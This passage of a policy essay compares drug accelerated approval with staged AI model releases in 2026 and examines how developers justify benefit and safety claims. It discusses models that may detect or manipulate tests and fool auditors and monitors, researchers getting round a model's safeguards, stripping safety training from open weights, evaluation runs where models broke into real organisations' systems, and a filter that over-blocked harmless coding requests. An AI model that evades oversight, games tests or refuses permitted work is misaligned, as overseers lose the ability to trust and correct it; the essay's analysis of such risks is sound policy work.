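Withdrawal had already become faster. In data from Liu and colleagues, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the study period, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. A typical trial takes years, so it is too early to credit the reform with much.

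### Conditions that firms can't easily escape

Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, they have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. METR had the same trouble recruiting programmers who wouldn't work without AI. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that FDA cancer officials therefore advise companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval. A company could satisfy a weak version of this rule by opening a trial and enrolling ten people, so the regulator should ask it to enroll a share of the patients, say half, before approval.

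If an approval has a fixed expiry date, the firm has to produce evidence by then or lose its permission, so it no longer benefits from delay. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to withdraw the product, and the firm can keep selling it while contesting the decision. In 2019 a large trial found that Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

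Firms can still ask for renewal. The EU's conditional drug approvals last one year, but ataluren, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, got one in 2014 and kept it through renewals until 2025, though later trials hadn't confirmed its benefit. Each renewal seems harmless because it lasts only a year, and patients who depend on the drug will plead for another. The regulator can limit renewals by saying at the start how many it will grant and for what reasons.

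Limiting who may use a product reduces the damage if it fails. But companies prefer broad labels, as with aducanumab, and American doctors may prescribe a drug outside its label. The permitted use also tends to broaden. Liu and colleagues found that 63% of conversions to full approval were for a different, usually broader, use than the original. Broadening the use is reasonable if the confirmatory trial covered the wider group, so the regulator should check that it did.

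Payment can depend on results too. Chelsee Jensen, in AJMC's *Price Caps During Accelerated Approval Would Help Address Financial Toxicity for Patients* (2025), proposes capping the price until the company confirms the benefit. A company that expects a later price cut can start with a higher price, so the cap has to apply from the first sale. Companies can also dispute the results. Under a British scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs, which began in 2002, prices were supposed to fall if patients did worse than predicted. The first results were worse than predicted, but the scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to cut prices. (Longer follow-up was kinder to the drugs.)

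The last condition is a penalty for missing the deadline. If a drug that will fail its trial earns $400 million a year, a fine of $1 million a day comes to only $365 million a year, so the company still profits from being late. It would be simpler for the regulator to hold back part of the revenue from the start and return it when the trial is finished, whatever the result. The company will blame any delay on outside events, and sometimes it will be right. If the drug gets a new owner, the original deadline should still apply.

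### The restricted AI releases of 2026

A developer can stage a release by user group (hospitals before the public), by function (everything except advanced hacking) or by access to the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists staged release among the controls developers should consider. Developers tried some form of it in four cases in 2026.

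| Model | Who decided | Who had access | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | More than 40 organisations | Attackers could misuse its skill at finding software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Commerce Department | Nobody, for 18 or 19 days | National security |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies at first | National security |
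| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions, from September | OpenAI | A small group of testers | The model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found flaws in every browser and operating system, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic chose partners such as Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, and said it needed safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs before offering models like this to everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who wasn't among the partners, called this a "reasonable trade-off" on his blog. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

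On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model, with stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. A report by Amazon researchers who had got round some of the safeguards prompted the ban. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws, so the marginal risk was small. Anthropic did this testing itself, but its list of models is specific enough for others to check.

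The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users got the model back on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives a duration of 18 days, which runs to the first date, while De Mooy's figure of 19 days fits the second. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

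It is less clear who decided on the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company limited the preview at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile users got the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the first 20 or so companies to get access. About two weeks later, after the Commerce Department's AI centre had tested the model, OpenAI released it to everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

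OpenAI restricted Astra under its own safety policy. The general model went on sale, but only selected testers, including the US government, got its full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wouldn't name the other testers. The company wants to widen access once it is confident that the model helps defenders without adding too much risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives no date for wider access and no measure of how much the model helps defenders.

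None of the published grounds or conditions in these four cases required evidence of benefit. The companies and officials asked whether the safeguards worked, and mentioned benefits only as reasons to give defenders access. But safeguards also have drawbacks for users. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. A regulator weighing benefit against risk would want to know how many more harmless requests it blocked.

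These releases therefore resembled an accelerated approval without the confirmatory trial. Adding one needn't be difficult. If 100 hospitals qualify for early access to a model and the developer can serve only 50, it can choose the 50 by lottery and compare them with the other 50. With so few hospitals, the comparison would detect only a fairly large effect, but it would still be more informative than giving access to the 50 most enthusiastic hospitals.

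The deadline would have to be much shorter than for a drug. Developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, according to Hyperdimensional, so a four-year study would finish long after users had moved to newer models. A developer could also escape an unfinished study by releasing a successor, as drug companies have gained time by selling the drug, so the duty to finish the study should carry over to the next version. Except in an emergency, customers should also get notice before a model is withdrawn, because they come to depend on it. De Mooy points out that Fable 5's users lost it without warning.

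### The case against restricted access

OpenAI said that the GPT-5.6 process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and that it shouldn't become permanent. OpenAI loses sales when it has to wait, but it is right that people who can't use a model get none of its benefits.

Hyperdimensional adds that society finds out what a general-purpose technology is for by letting many people try it. Developers also need many real users to learn which safeguards get in the way. These are good reasons to move quickly from 40 organisations to 4,000, but not to skip the stages, since a developer can learn a lot from 4,000 organisations.

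The other concern in the essay is that restricted access gives the most powerful technology to people who already have the most power. De Mooy similarly criticises the government's list, which had grown to roughly 100 organisations by August with no published criteria. She calls it industrial policy without accountability, because small firms and researchers have no standing to negotiate a place. A bank on the list can fix its software months before a rival that isn't. The developer's incentives are no better if it chooses who gets access, since OpenAI is courting customers for the same defensive work, which Fortune describes as a critical source of revenue.

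Published criteria and a lottery among those who qualify would deal with much of the favouritism. De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, with release as the default when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This deadline protects developers from officials who never decide, while an expiry date on a drug's approval would protect patients from companies that never finish a trial. A staged release could use both, with a short limit on the first review and an expiry date on any permission that follows.

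### Why published weights break the scheme

All of this assumes that someone can switch the model off. Anthropic could do that with Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model, and, as TechCentral puts it, "no authority anywhere can recall or pause it."

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that users can remove the model's filters, retrain it to ignore its safety training, and pass on the altered copy. A regulator could still attach conditions to the release, but it couldn't enforce them against someone with a copy, and it would struggle to collect evidence about how the copies are used.

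The developer therefore has to supply the proof beforehand. In the example at the start of this section, a product that can never leave the market needs a 40% chance of working, compared with 12% for one that the regulator can remove after two years. The regulator should also ask for different evidence. Tests of the model with its filters on say little about a version without them, so the developer should test a copy that experts have deliberately retrained for misuse. And if people could get most of the benefit through the developer's own servers, only the rest is attributable to publishing the weights. (The benefits claimed for open weights, such as research and local control, are a separate question.)

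Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If that is right, a regulator that demands proof of safety will refuse every powerful open model. To approve any, it would have to state how much risk it accepts, and still require the margin of benefit over harm that an irreversible release calls for.

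Publishing a model's weights adds less risk, but also less benefit, once similar weights are public. Zhang cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A developer can use that interval to offer the model on its own servers and measure who benefits, then publish the weights if the evidence supports doing so. The trial will provide a fair amount of evidence about the benefits, but much less about what people would do with a copy that nobody can monitor.

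## Claims that a frontier model's release benefits society

The hospital model in earlier sections had a single use, and a trial could measure how well it worked. Developers of frontier models usually make wider claims, for example that a release will speed up science or make the economy more productive. It isn't obvious that a regulator can hold such claims to the standards for drugs and mergers.

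### What approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine why drug approval works. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before going further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The firm tests carefully because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and the regulator can justify a refusal because it has the data. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well because they make most of their money from their newest products and will soon need the regulator's approval again.

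This system depends on the drug regulator's ability to tell what the product is, measure what it does, and see that the firm is testing it. People rarely notice these conditions with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell write mainly about risks, but a regulator needs the same conditions to judge benefits.

The first condition is a problem because a model is much harder to define than a pill. Companies that build on a model can retrain it, connect it to other software or add their own filters, any of which can affect what it does. Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, focused on Claude Opus 4.6. By August, the company was describing training faults in five newer models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the second report. A two-year trial of Opus 4.6 would have ended long after most customers had switched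 to other models.

Drug law has a partial answer. A company that copies an existing drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials if it shows that patients absorb the copy in the same way. The FDA also lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass, so they don't need a new application every time. A regulator could accept an old hospital trial as evidence for a new version of a model if the new version gives equally good advice on, say, 2,000 recorded cases. Advice on recorded cases is only a proxy for patients' health, but this check would take days instead of years.

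A frontier model's risks are harder to assess than a drug's. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they have results from thousands of patients. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong or say how likely it is. Benefits are easier to measure in this respect because most of them are ordinary and frequent. Researchers can count how many patients recovered, for example.

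A model's benefits are harder to add up than a drug's, because one user's gain can be another person's loss. If a model helps someone write a better job application, she may get a job that another applicant would have got. A trial that gave the model to half of the applicants would find a large benefit, even if giving it to everyone would not change who got the jobs.

Economists can test whether a program helps some people at the expense of others by varying the share of people in each area who are offered it. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) did this in a French experiment on help for young jobseekers and found that some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who hadn't been offered the help. A regulator could ask for the same design when people use a model to compete with each other, but it would be a waste of money for a model that reads X-rays.

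The third condition is that the regulator can see the testing. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs clinics, patients and official permission. A developer can run a benchmark overnight without anyone outside the company knowing. However, a study good enough to support a claim about patients or workers needs hospitals or employers to take part, and the regulator can ask them about it. A developer can therefore hide benchmark results, which are weaker evidence, more easily than it can hide such a study.

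Drug regulation doesn't fully meet these conditions either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26.

Models also differ from drugs in when approval should happen, because a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, while thieves could steal an unreleased model and its developer may already be using it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model heavily for coding and other work, and has no current plans to release it. A regulator that examined models only at release would not examine this one unless those plans changed. Anthropic also couldn't justify the risk of keeping the model by citing the public benefits of releasing it.

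Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but that it is too early to say they never will. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until more than half a century later. During that time, researchers were also learning how to run good trials.

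For benefits, the standards carry over fairly well to one use of a model, and poorly to its release as a whole.

### What a regulator could ask for instead

A regulator could assess a model's benefits by looking at a few named uses, much as drug agencies approve a drug for particular diseases. The developer could name the uses it expects to matter most and support each with evidence. If the verified benefits of three uses come to $600 million a year and the expected harm from release is $400 million, the regulator can approve the model without valuing its thousands of other uses. If the three uses are worth only $300 million, the regulator can't tell whether the others make up the difference.

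The count of harms has to cover every use of the model, because a release makes all of them possible. Because the developer will pick the uses that make its model look best, the regulator should add others, including some that may leave people worse off, such as students getting a model to do their homework.

Regulators could also ask for evidence in proportion to how much their decision relies on the benefit. If a model adds almost no risk, even a small benefit justifies releasing it, so regulators don't need a $40 million trial to measure that benefit. Anthropic takes this approach in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company keeps its discussion of benefits short because it considers the risks low, and writes that the section may become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise.

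Requiring less evidence of benefit when risk is low is reasonable, but it lets a developer avoid proving the benefit by giving itself a low risk rating. The risk can also rise before a developer has time to gather good evidence. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". By August the rating was "low", and the company was less confident in it, according to thezvi. Few hospital trials could start and finish in those six months, so a developer should begin collecting evidence of benefit while the risk is still low.

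The regulator could also judge the risk alone and leave benefits to the market. American DMVs do this when they license drivers, testing whether people can drive safely without judging whether their journeys are worthwhile. The investor David Sacks has complained that Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

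The argument for this option is that customers stop paying for useless products and officials are bad at predicting what people will do with a new technology. This argument is strongest when customers can see the results and bear the consequences. But a customer's payment shows only that she expects to gain, and METR's programmers were wrong about whether they had gained even after finishing the work. Nor is her payment evidence of a benefit to people who face the risk without using the model.

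A regulator that ignores benefits must still decide how much risk to accept. People tolerate deaths on the roads because driving is useful, and they wouldn't tolerate as many from a toy. Any limit above zero therefore rests on some assumption about benefits. That assumption hardly matters for low-risk models, and ignoring benefits is probably the best option for them, but somebody should check the assumption when a model might cause a disaster.

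### How developers justify their decisions

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must include a *risk-benefit determination*, which explains whether and why the company believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified.

The February report states its determination in two sentences near the end. Anthropic believes that the risks are low, with a caveat about speeding up other developers, and that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The preceding pages list those things under three headings: helping especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and informing the world about AI.

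| What Anthropic offers as evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits | The price | How many nonprofits took up the offer, and what they achieved |
| More than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors in 28 days | Use | Whether their research went better than it would have with other tools |
| Other developers use its safety methods | Nothing, since the report gives no count | Whether those developers' models became safer as a result |
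| It advised policymakers and supported California's SB 53 | Nothing beyond the activity itself | Whether the law would have passed anyway |

The report's only figures for benefits to anyone are the discounts and the number of scientists. Neither measures an outcome, and the report doesn't combine them into a total or compare them with the risks. Anthropic addresses the baseline in principle by saying it considers only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without that contribution.

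The claim is also about the company rather than any particular release. Anthropic argues that it can provide these benefits only while it is one of the leading developers. Almost any new model would help it stay in that position, so the argument could support almost any release. Anthropic writes that it doesn't want to preserve its position "at all costs", but the report doesn't state what it would refuse to sacrifice.

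Anthropic acknowledges that its work may help other developers build powerful models without matching safeguards, and that it isn't clear whether faster AI development is good or bad overall. If it is bad, the harm could outweigh everything in the table.

According to the February report, Anthropic had strong filters against help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and considered extending them to cover new kinds. It worried that this could hold back useful research in the life sciences, and wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would justify the loss to society. The supposed benefit to research therefore already counted against a stronger safeguard, but the report contains no estimate of its size. Anthropic could have estimated it by running the wider filter on a sample of past requests and asking biologists how many of the blocked ones were legitimate and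 how easily the researchers could have managed without an answer.

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. According to the blogger thezvi, the benefits section is again a list of things the company has done, such as delaying the wider release of Mythos Preview, supporting state laws and publishing information about its models. Anthropic again concluded that it passes the test. Thezvi sees some merit in several items on the list, but remarks that "they would think that" and that the company can't be objective about it.

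Benefits and catastrophes are both hard to quantify, but Anthropic has roughly estimated the risk of one catastrophe and could do the same for a benefit. According to thezvi, it multiplied guesses at the chances that a group would try to build a new biological weapon, succeed and then use it, and treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate. For a benefit, suppose each of the 10,000 scientists saves two hours a week and works 50 weeks a year. That is a million hours, worth $60 million at $60 an hour. If other tools would have saved them 1.8 of those hours each week, the attributable benefit is $6 million. A critic could dispute each of these invented inputs, but couldn't do that with a list of activities.

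Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, normally find out afterwards, but they must approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are risky anyway. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and leaves out important information. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic (2026).

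METR reviewed a risk claim in Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If METR had reviewed the benefits in a similar way, it would have had very little evidence to examine.

The other large developers' policies require even less on benefits. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says the company considers both benefits and risks, but sets no standard of proof for the benefits.

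The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also concentrates on risk. Under its 2025 safety chapter, a developer defines levels of risk in advance, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The chapter doesn't require evidence of benefit at this step. Since developers write and justify their own criteria, a developer could set a looser limit because it thinks its model is useful, without having to prove it.

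### Productivity

Productivity claims are the easiest of the broad claims to test, because companies already record much of what their workers do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the better studies, looked at about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. It found that workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and that newer workers gained the most. A resolved problem is close to what customers want, so this is good evidence of a benefit in that job.

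Programming shows how easily a company can measure the wrong thing. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. A developer could truthfully advertise the 180% figure even though the people who use software may have gained very little.

Part of the gap can arise even if the tool works as advertised, because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose writing code is 36% of that work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while the rest, such as testing and deciding what to build, takes as long as before. The total time falls to 77% of what it was (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), so the team can produce 30% more releases.

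The flat downloads are harder to interpret, because the extra software may be of little use or people may have no time to try more of it. Download counts also exclude programs that companies write for themselves. A regulator would need to ask the companies whether those programs saved money or replaced something they used to buy.

Producing more code can cause problems that appear later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters worked much faster, but only temporarily. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks, and these increases lasted. Newer models may write cleaner code than the ones those projects used, but the study is still a good reason to measure the effect for longer than the first few months.

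According to Benzinga, Anthropic says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its products and that its research is significantly faster, but it doesn't yet believe it is moving twice as fast. If even the model's developer doesn't believe its speed has doubled, regulators should be wary of anyone who estimates economic gains directly from the share of code a model writes.

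None of these results measures the benefit of releasing one more model. Programmers already have capable tools, so the baseline for a new release is last year's model. To show that benefit, a developer would have to give some teams the new model and others last year's, then compare the working software they deliver.

### Health

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published one of the largest studies of a language model in ordinary medical care. Penda had built a tool on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then about a year old, that checked clinicians' decisions during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records.

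Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is much better evidence than an exam score, because the patients were real and the clinicians were free to ignore the advice. But the reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better note-taking. OpenAI also helped run this study of its own model.

The study didn't show that patients were healthier. When staff followed up with patients, 3.8% of the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. That difference could easily be chance. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If the difference is real, the tool would help one extra patient in every 200, which might still be worthwhile because the tool is cheap to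 run.

The benefit also depended on a lot of work by Penda, which fitted the tool into its clinicians' routine, coached them and tracked whether they acted on the tool's warnings. Another clinic chain that bought the same model and did none of this might see no improvement. A developer that claims the same result for every clinic is assuming that they will all make the same effort.

Patients who consult a model on their own may gain less. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Those using the models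 often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A regulator could test this by repeating the experiment with newer models, which would require volunteers but no patients.

Penda got the Kenyan result with GPT-4o, which was already on sale, so the result supports helping more clinics use existing models. A developer that cites it to justify a new release has to show that the new model would prevent errors that GPT-4o misses.

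### Science

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have contributed an important step to work that the group had mostly done.

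Claude's share of the benefit depends on what the scientists would have found without it. Claude saved a month if they would have made the same discovery a month later, but it contributed much more if they had been stuck for two years and had no other ideas. The best evidence would be dated laboratory notes and the full record of what people typed into the model. A checker could use these to see which ideas came first and from whom. The developer would probably hold some of this evidence and the scientists the rest, so the regulator should ask both for it.

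A single discovery is weak evidence for a general claim, even if Claude was entirely responsible for it. If each of the 10,000 scientists who used Anthropic's connectors had a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a notable discovery in a given year without AI, about ten would make one, and the company could announce ten discoveries by Claude's users. To learn whether Claude helped, a regulator needs to know how many projects used it, how many of those failed, and how similar projects did without it.

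Large reported benefits can also be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely discussed 2024 paper by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more new materials with an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Outsiders had found the result plausible but hadn't been able to examine the data.

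Protein research offers a better model for testing. In a regular contest called CASP, entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not published. Nobody can look up the answers, and the organisers see the failures as well as the successes. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than its rivals, which convinced many scientists that the advance was real. A regulator could ask laboratories to hold back unpublished results and see whether a model can work them out from what was known before. The enzyme case couldn't serve as this kind of test, because the group had told Claude its findings.

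Testing whether a model can solve scientific problems does not show whether society will benefit. If a model suggests 1,000 promising drugs but hospitals can run trials of only ten, trial capacity limits how quickly patients get new cures. A developer that claims its model will bring cures sooner should therefore state how many extra candidates hospitals could test.

### Open weights

Developers who publish their models' weights claim further benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including wider innovation, easier scientific research and less concentration of power. These claims are about publishing the weights, so the baseline is a world where the developer offers the same model only through its own servers and people can already download older models.

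| Claimed benefit | How to measure it | What to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can study how the model works | Findings that other researchers later confirmed or used | Findings they could have made on older open models or with supervised access |
| Hospitals and others can keep their data private | Organisations that began using AI because they could run it themselves | Those that would have accepted a secure service from the developer |
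| Competition lowers prices | Rivals' prices before and after the release, for similar models | The fall in prices that was already under way |
| People can adapt the model, for example to a neglected language | How well speakers complete real tasks with the adapted version | How well they do with the best closed model |
| Nobody can take the model away | Losses that users avoid when a closed service stops | Losses they could avoid by switching to another service |

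The claim that a model is more valuable if nobody can switch it off is easier to take seriously after June 2026, when users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks. A regulator could ask businesses how much that interruption cost them. Many probably switched to another model within hours, but some may have had to stop work. Multiplying the cost to those that stopped by the chance of another shutdown gives a rough value for a model that nobody can switch off. However, being unable to switch a model off is a serious drawback if it turns out to be dangerous.

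Download counts, which developers often cite, are a poor measure of benefit. One company's software may automatically download the same model thousands of times, while a hospital that downloads it once may use it for years. The developer can't see what either does with it. Surveys of organisations that run open models would be more informative, especially if they covered what each organisation would have used instead.

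The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated benefit. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion. They estimated that if every company using those programs had to write its own copy, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as much. People usually quote the second figure. But without free software, companies would have bought shared products instead of each writing their own, so the loss would have been well below $8.8 trillion.

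A developer could also greatly overstate the benefit of releasing an open model by counting what every user would have to spend to train a similar one. Without the release, most users would pay for a closed model or download a slightly older open one. The fees they save, plus the value of whatever they can do only with the weights, are a much better estimate of what publication adds.

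## Claims that a frontier model's release improves safety

A developer that calls a release good for safety may mean that the model is safe enough to release, or that releasing it will make the world safer, for example by helping people fix insecure software. Only the second is a benefit claim, and either can be true without the other. A model can pass every safety test without doing anyone any good, and a model that finds software flaws might prevent more break-ins than it causes and still be dangerous in other ways.

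The regulator should ask whether the developer is claiming that the model is safe or that releasing it would do good. Otherwise the developer can respond to doubts about the model's dangers by describing its benefits, or present good safety test results as proof that the model is needed.

### Why tests can't prove that a model is safe

Calling a model safe means claiming that it won't do certain terrible things or help anyone else do them. However many tests the model passes, some doubt remains, because a single bad result could still disprove the claim.

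Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 tasks and sees no harmful behaviour. If the true rate were 0.3%, the tester would still see none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, n tests with no harmful behaviour show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million such tests, and a popular model may handle more requests than that in a day.

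Even three million tests would help only if they resembled real use. Attackers keep trying requests until one works, rather than picking them at random. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) states that the company expects to keep meeting its standard on sabotage by AI models but can't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

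A developer can most easily show that a model poses no danger when the model lacks the ability to cause harm. A model that can't write working code won't take over a computer network. But developers are losing this kind of evidence as models improve. According to Axios, in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, the unreleased model it uses internally, because the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability.

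### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have written them for decades. The writer starts with the overall claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing over a general impression of safety.

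Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview in April, is built roughly like this. It deals with the danger that the model might cause serious harm on its own initiative:

1. To do so, the model would have to attempt something harmful, and the attempt would have to succeed.
2. An attempt is unlikely, because Anthropic's audits, its training records and its experience with earlier models show no sign of dangerous long-term goals.
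3. Success is unlikely, because Anthropic monitors the model and restricts what it can do.
4. Both points hold for six specific routes to harm, such as corrupting the training data of later models.
5. The overall risk is therefore "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model would attempt harm and a 1% chance that an attempt would get past the monitoring. (Anthropic doesn't give such figures.) If the two are independent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But Anthropic supports both steps of its argument partly with the same tests of whether the model can act covertly. If those tests are wrong, the model may be able to fool both the auditors and the monitors. If half of all attempts would then get past the monitoring, the risk is 1 in 200, fifty times higher, though neither step looks much weaker by itself.

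Anthropic's August report used a more elaborate version of the argument. According to thezvi, the company accepted in the report that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. A regulator can use this to decide which tests to repeat first.

A safety case can also omit routes to harm. Thezvi objects that dealing with the known ones doesn't rule out those that nobody listed, and gives an example from Anthropic's testing. In the summer of 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Step 3 depends on Anthropic noticing such incidents, but it hadn't noticed these when they happened.

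In April the company reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It still concluded that Mythos Preview was safe enough for limited use.

Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophes. Thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic judges its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. The policy itself says that third parties should probably judge these arguments across the industry. Thezvi concedes that a government with this power could abuse it. That risk is a reason to write down what an argument must contain before anyone submits one.

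### Giving defenders the tools first

A safety case can show at most that a release does no great harm, so a developer that claims the release will make the world safer needs another argument. The most concrete one concerns software flaws, which attackers and defenders can both use a model to find. If defenders get the model first, they can fix the flaws before attackers find them.

Improving safety was Anthropic's reason for offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. In June it announced that it would extend the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (Anthropic (2026)). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) credits the project with finding 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

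That is a lot of flaws, but the count comes from the developer's own project, and the article doesn't say how many of them software makers confirmed or fixed. The difference can be large, as these invented figures show:

| Stage | Number | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a critical flaw | 10,000 | The developer |
| The software's maker confirms it | 7,000 | The makers |
| The maker fixes it | 3,500 | The makers |
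| Users install the fix in time | 2,100 | The organisations that run the software |
| Attackers would otherwise have found and used the flaw | 105 | Nobody directly, so someone has to estimate it from past attacks |

Only the last row shows the benefit attributable to the release. Preventing 105 serious attacks could still be worth billions of dollars, but a regulator that relied on the first row would overstate the number prevented by a factor of about 95.

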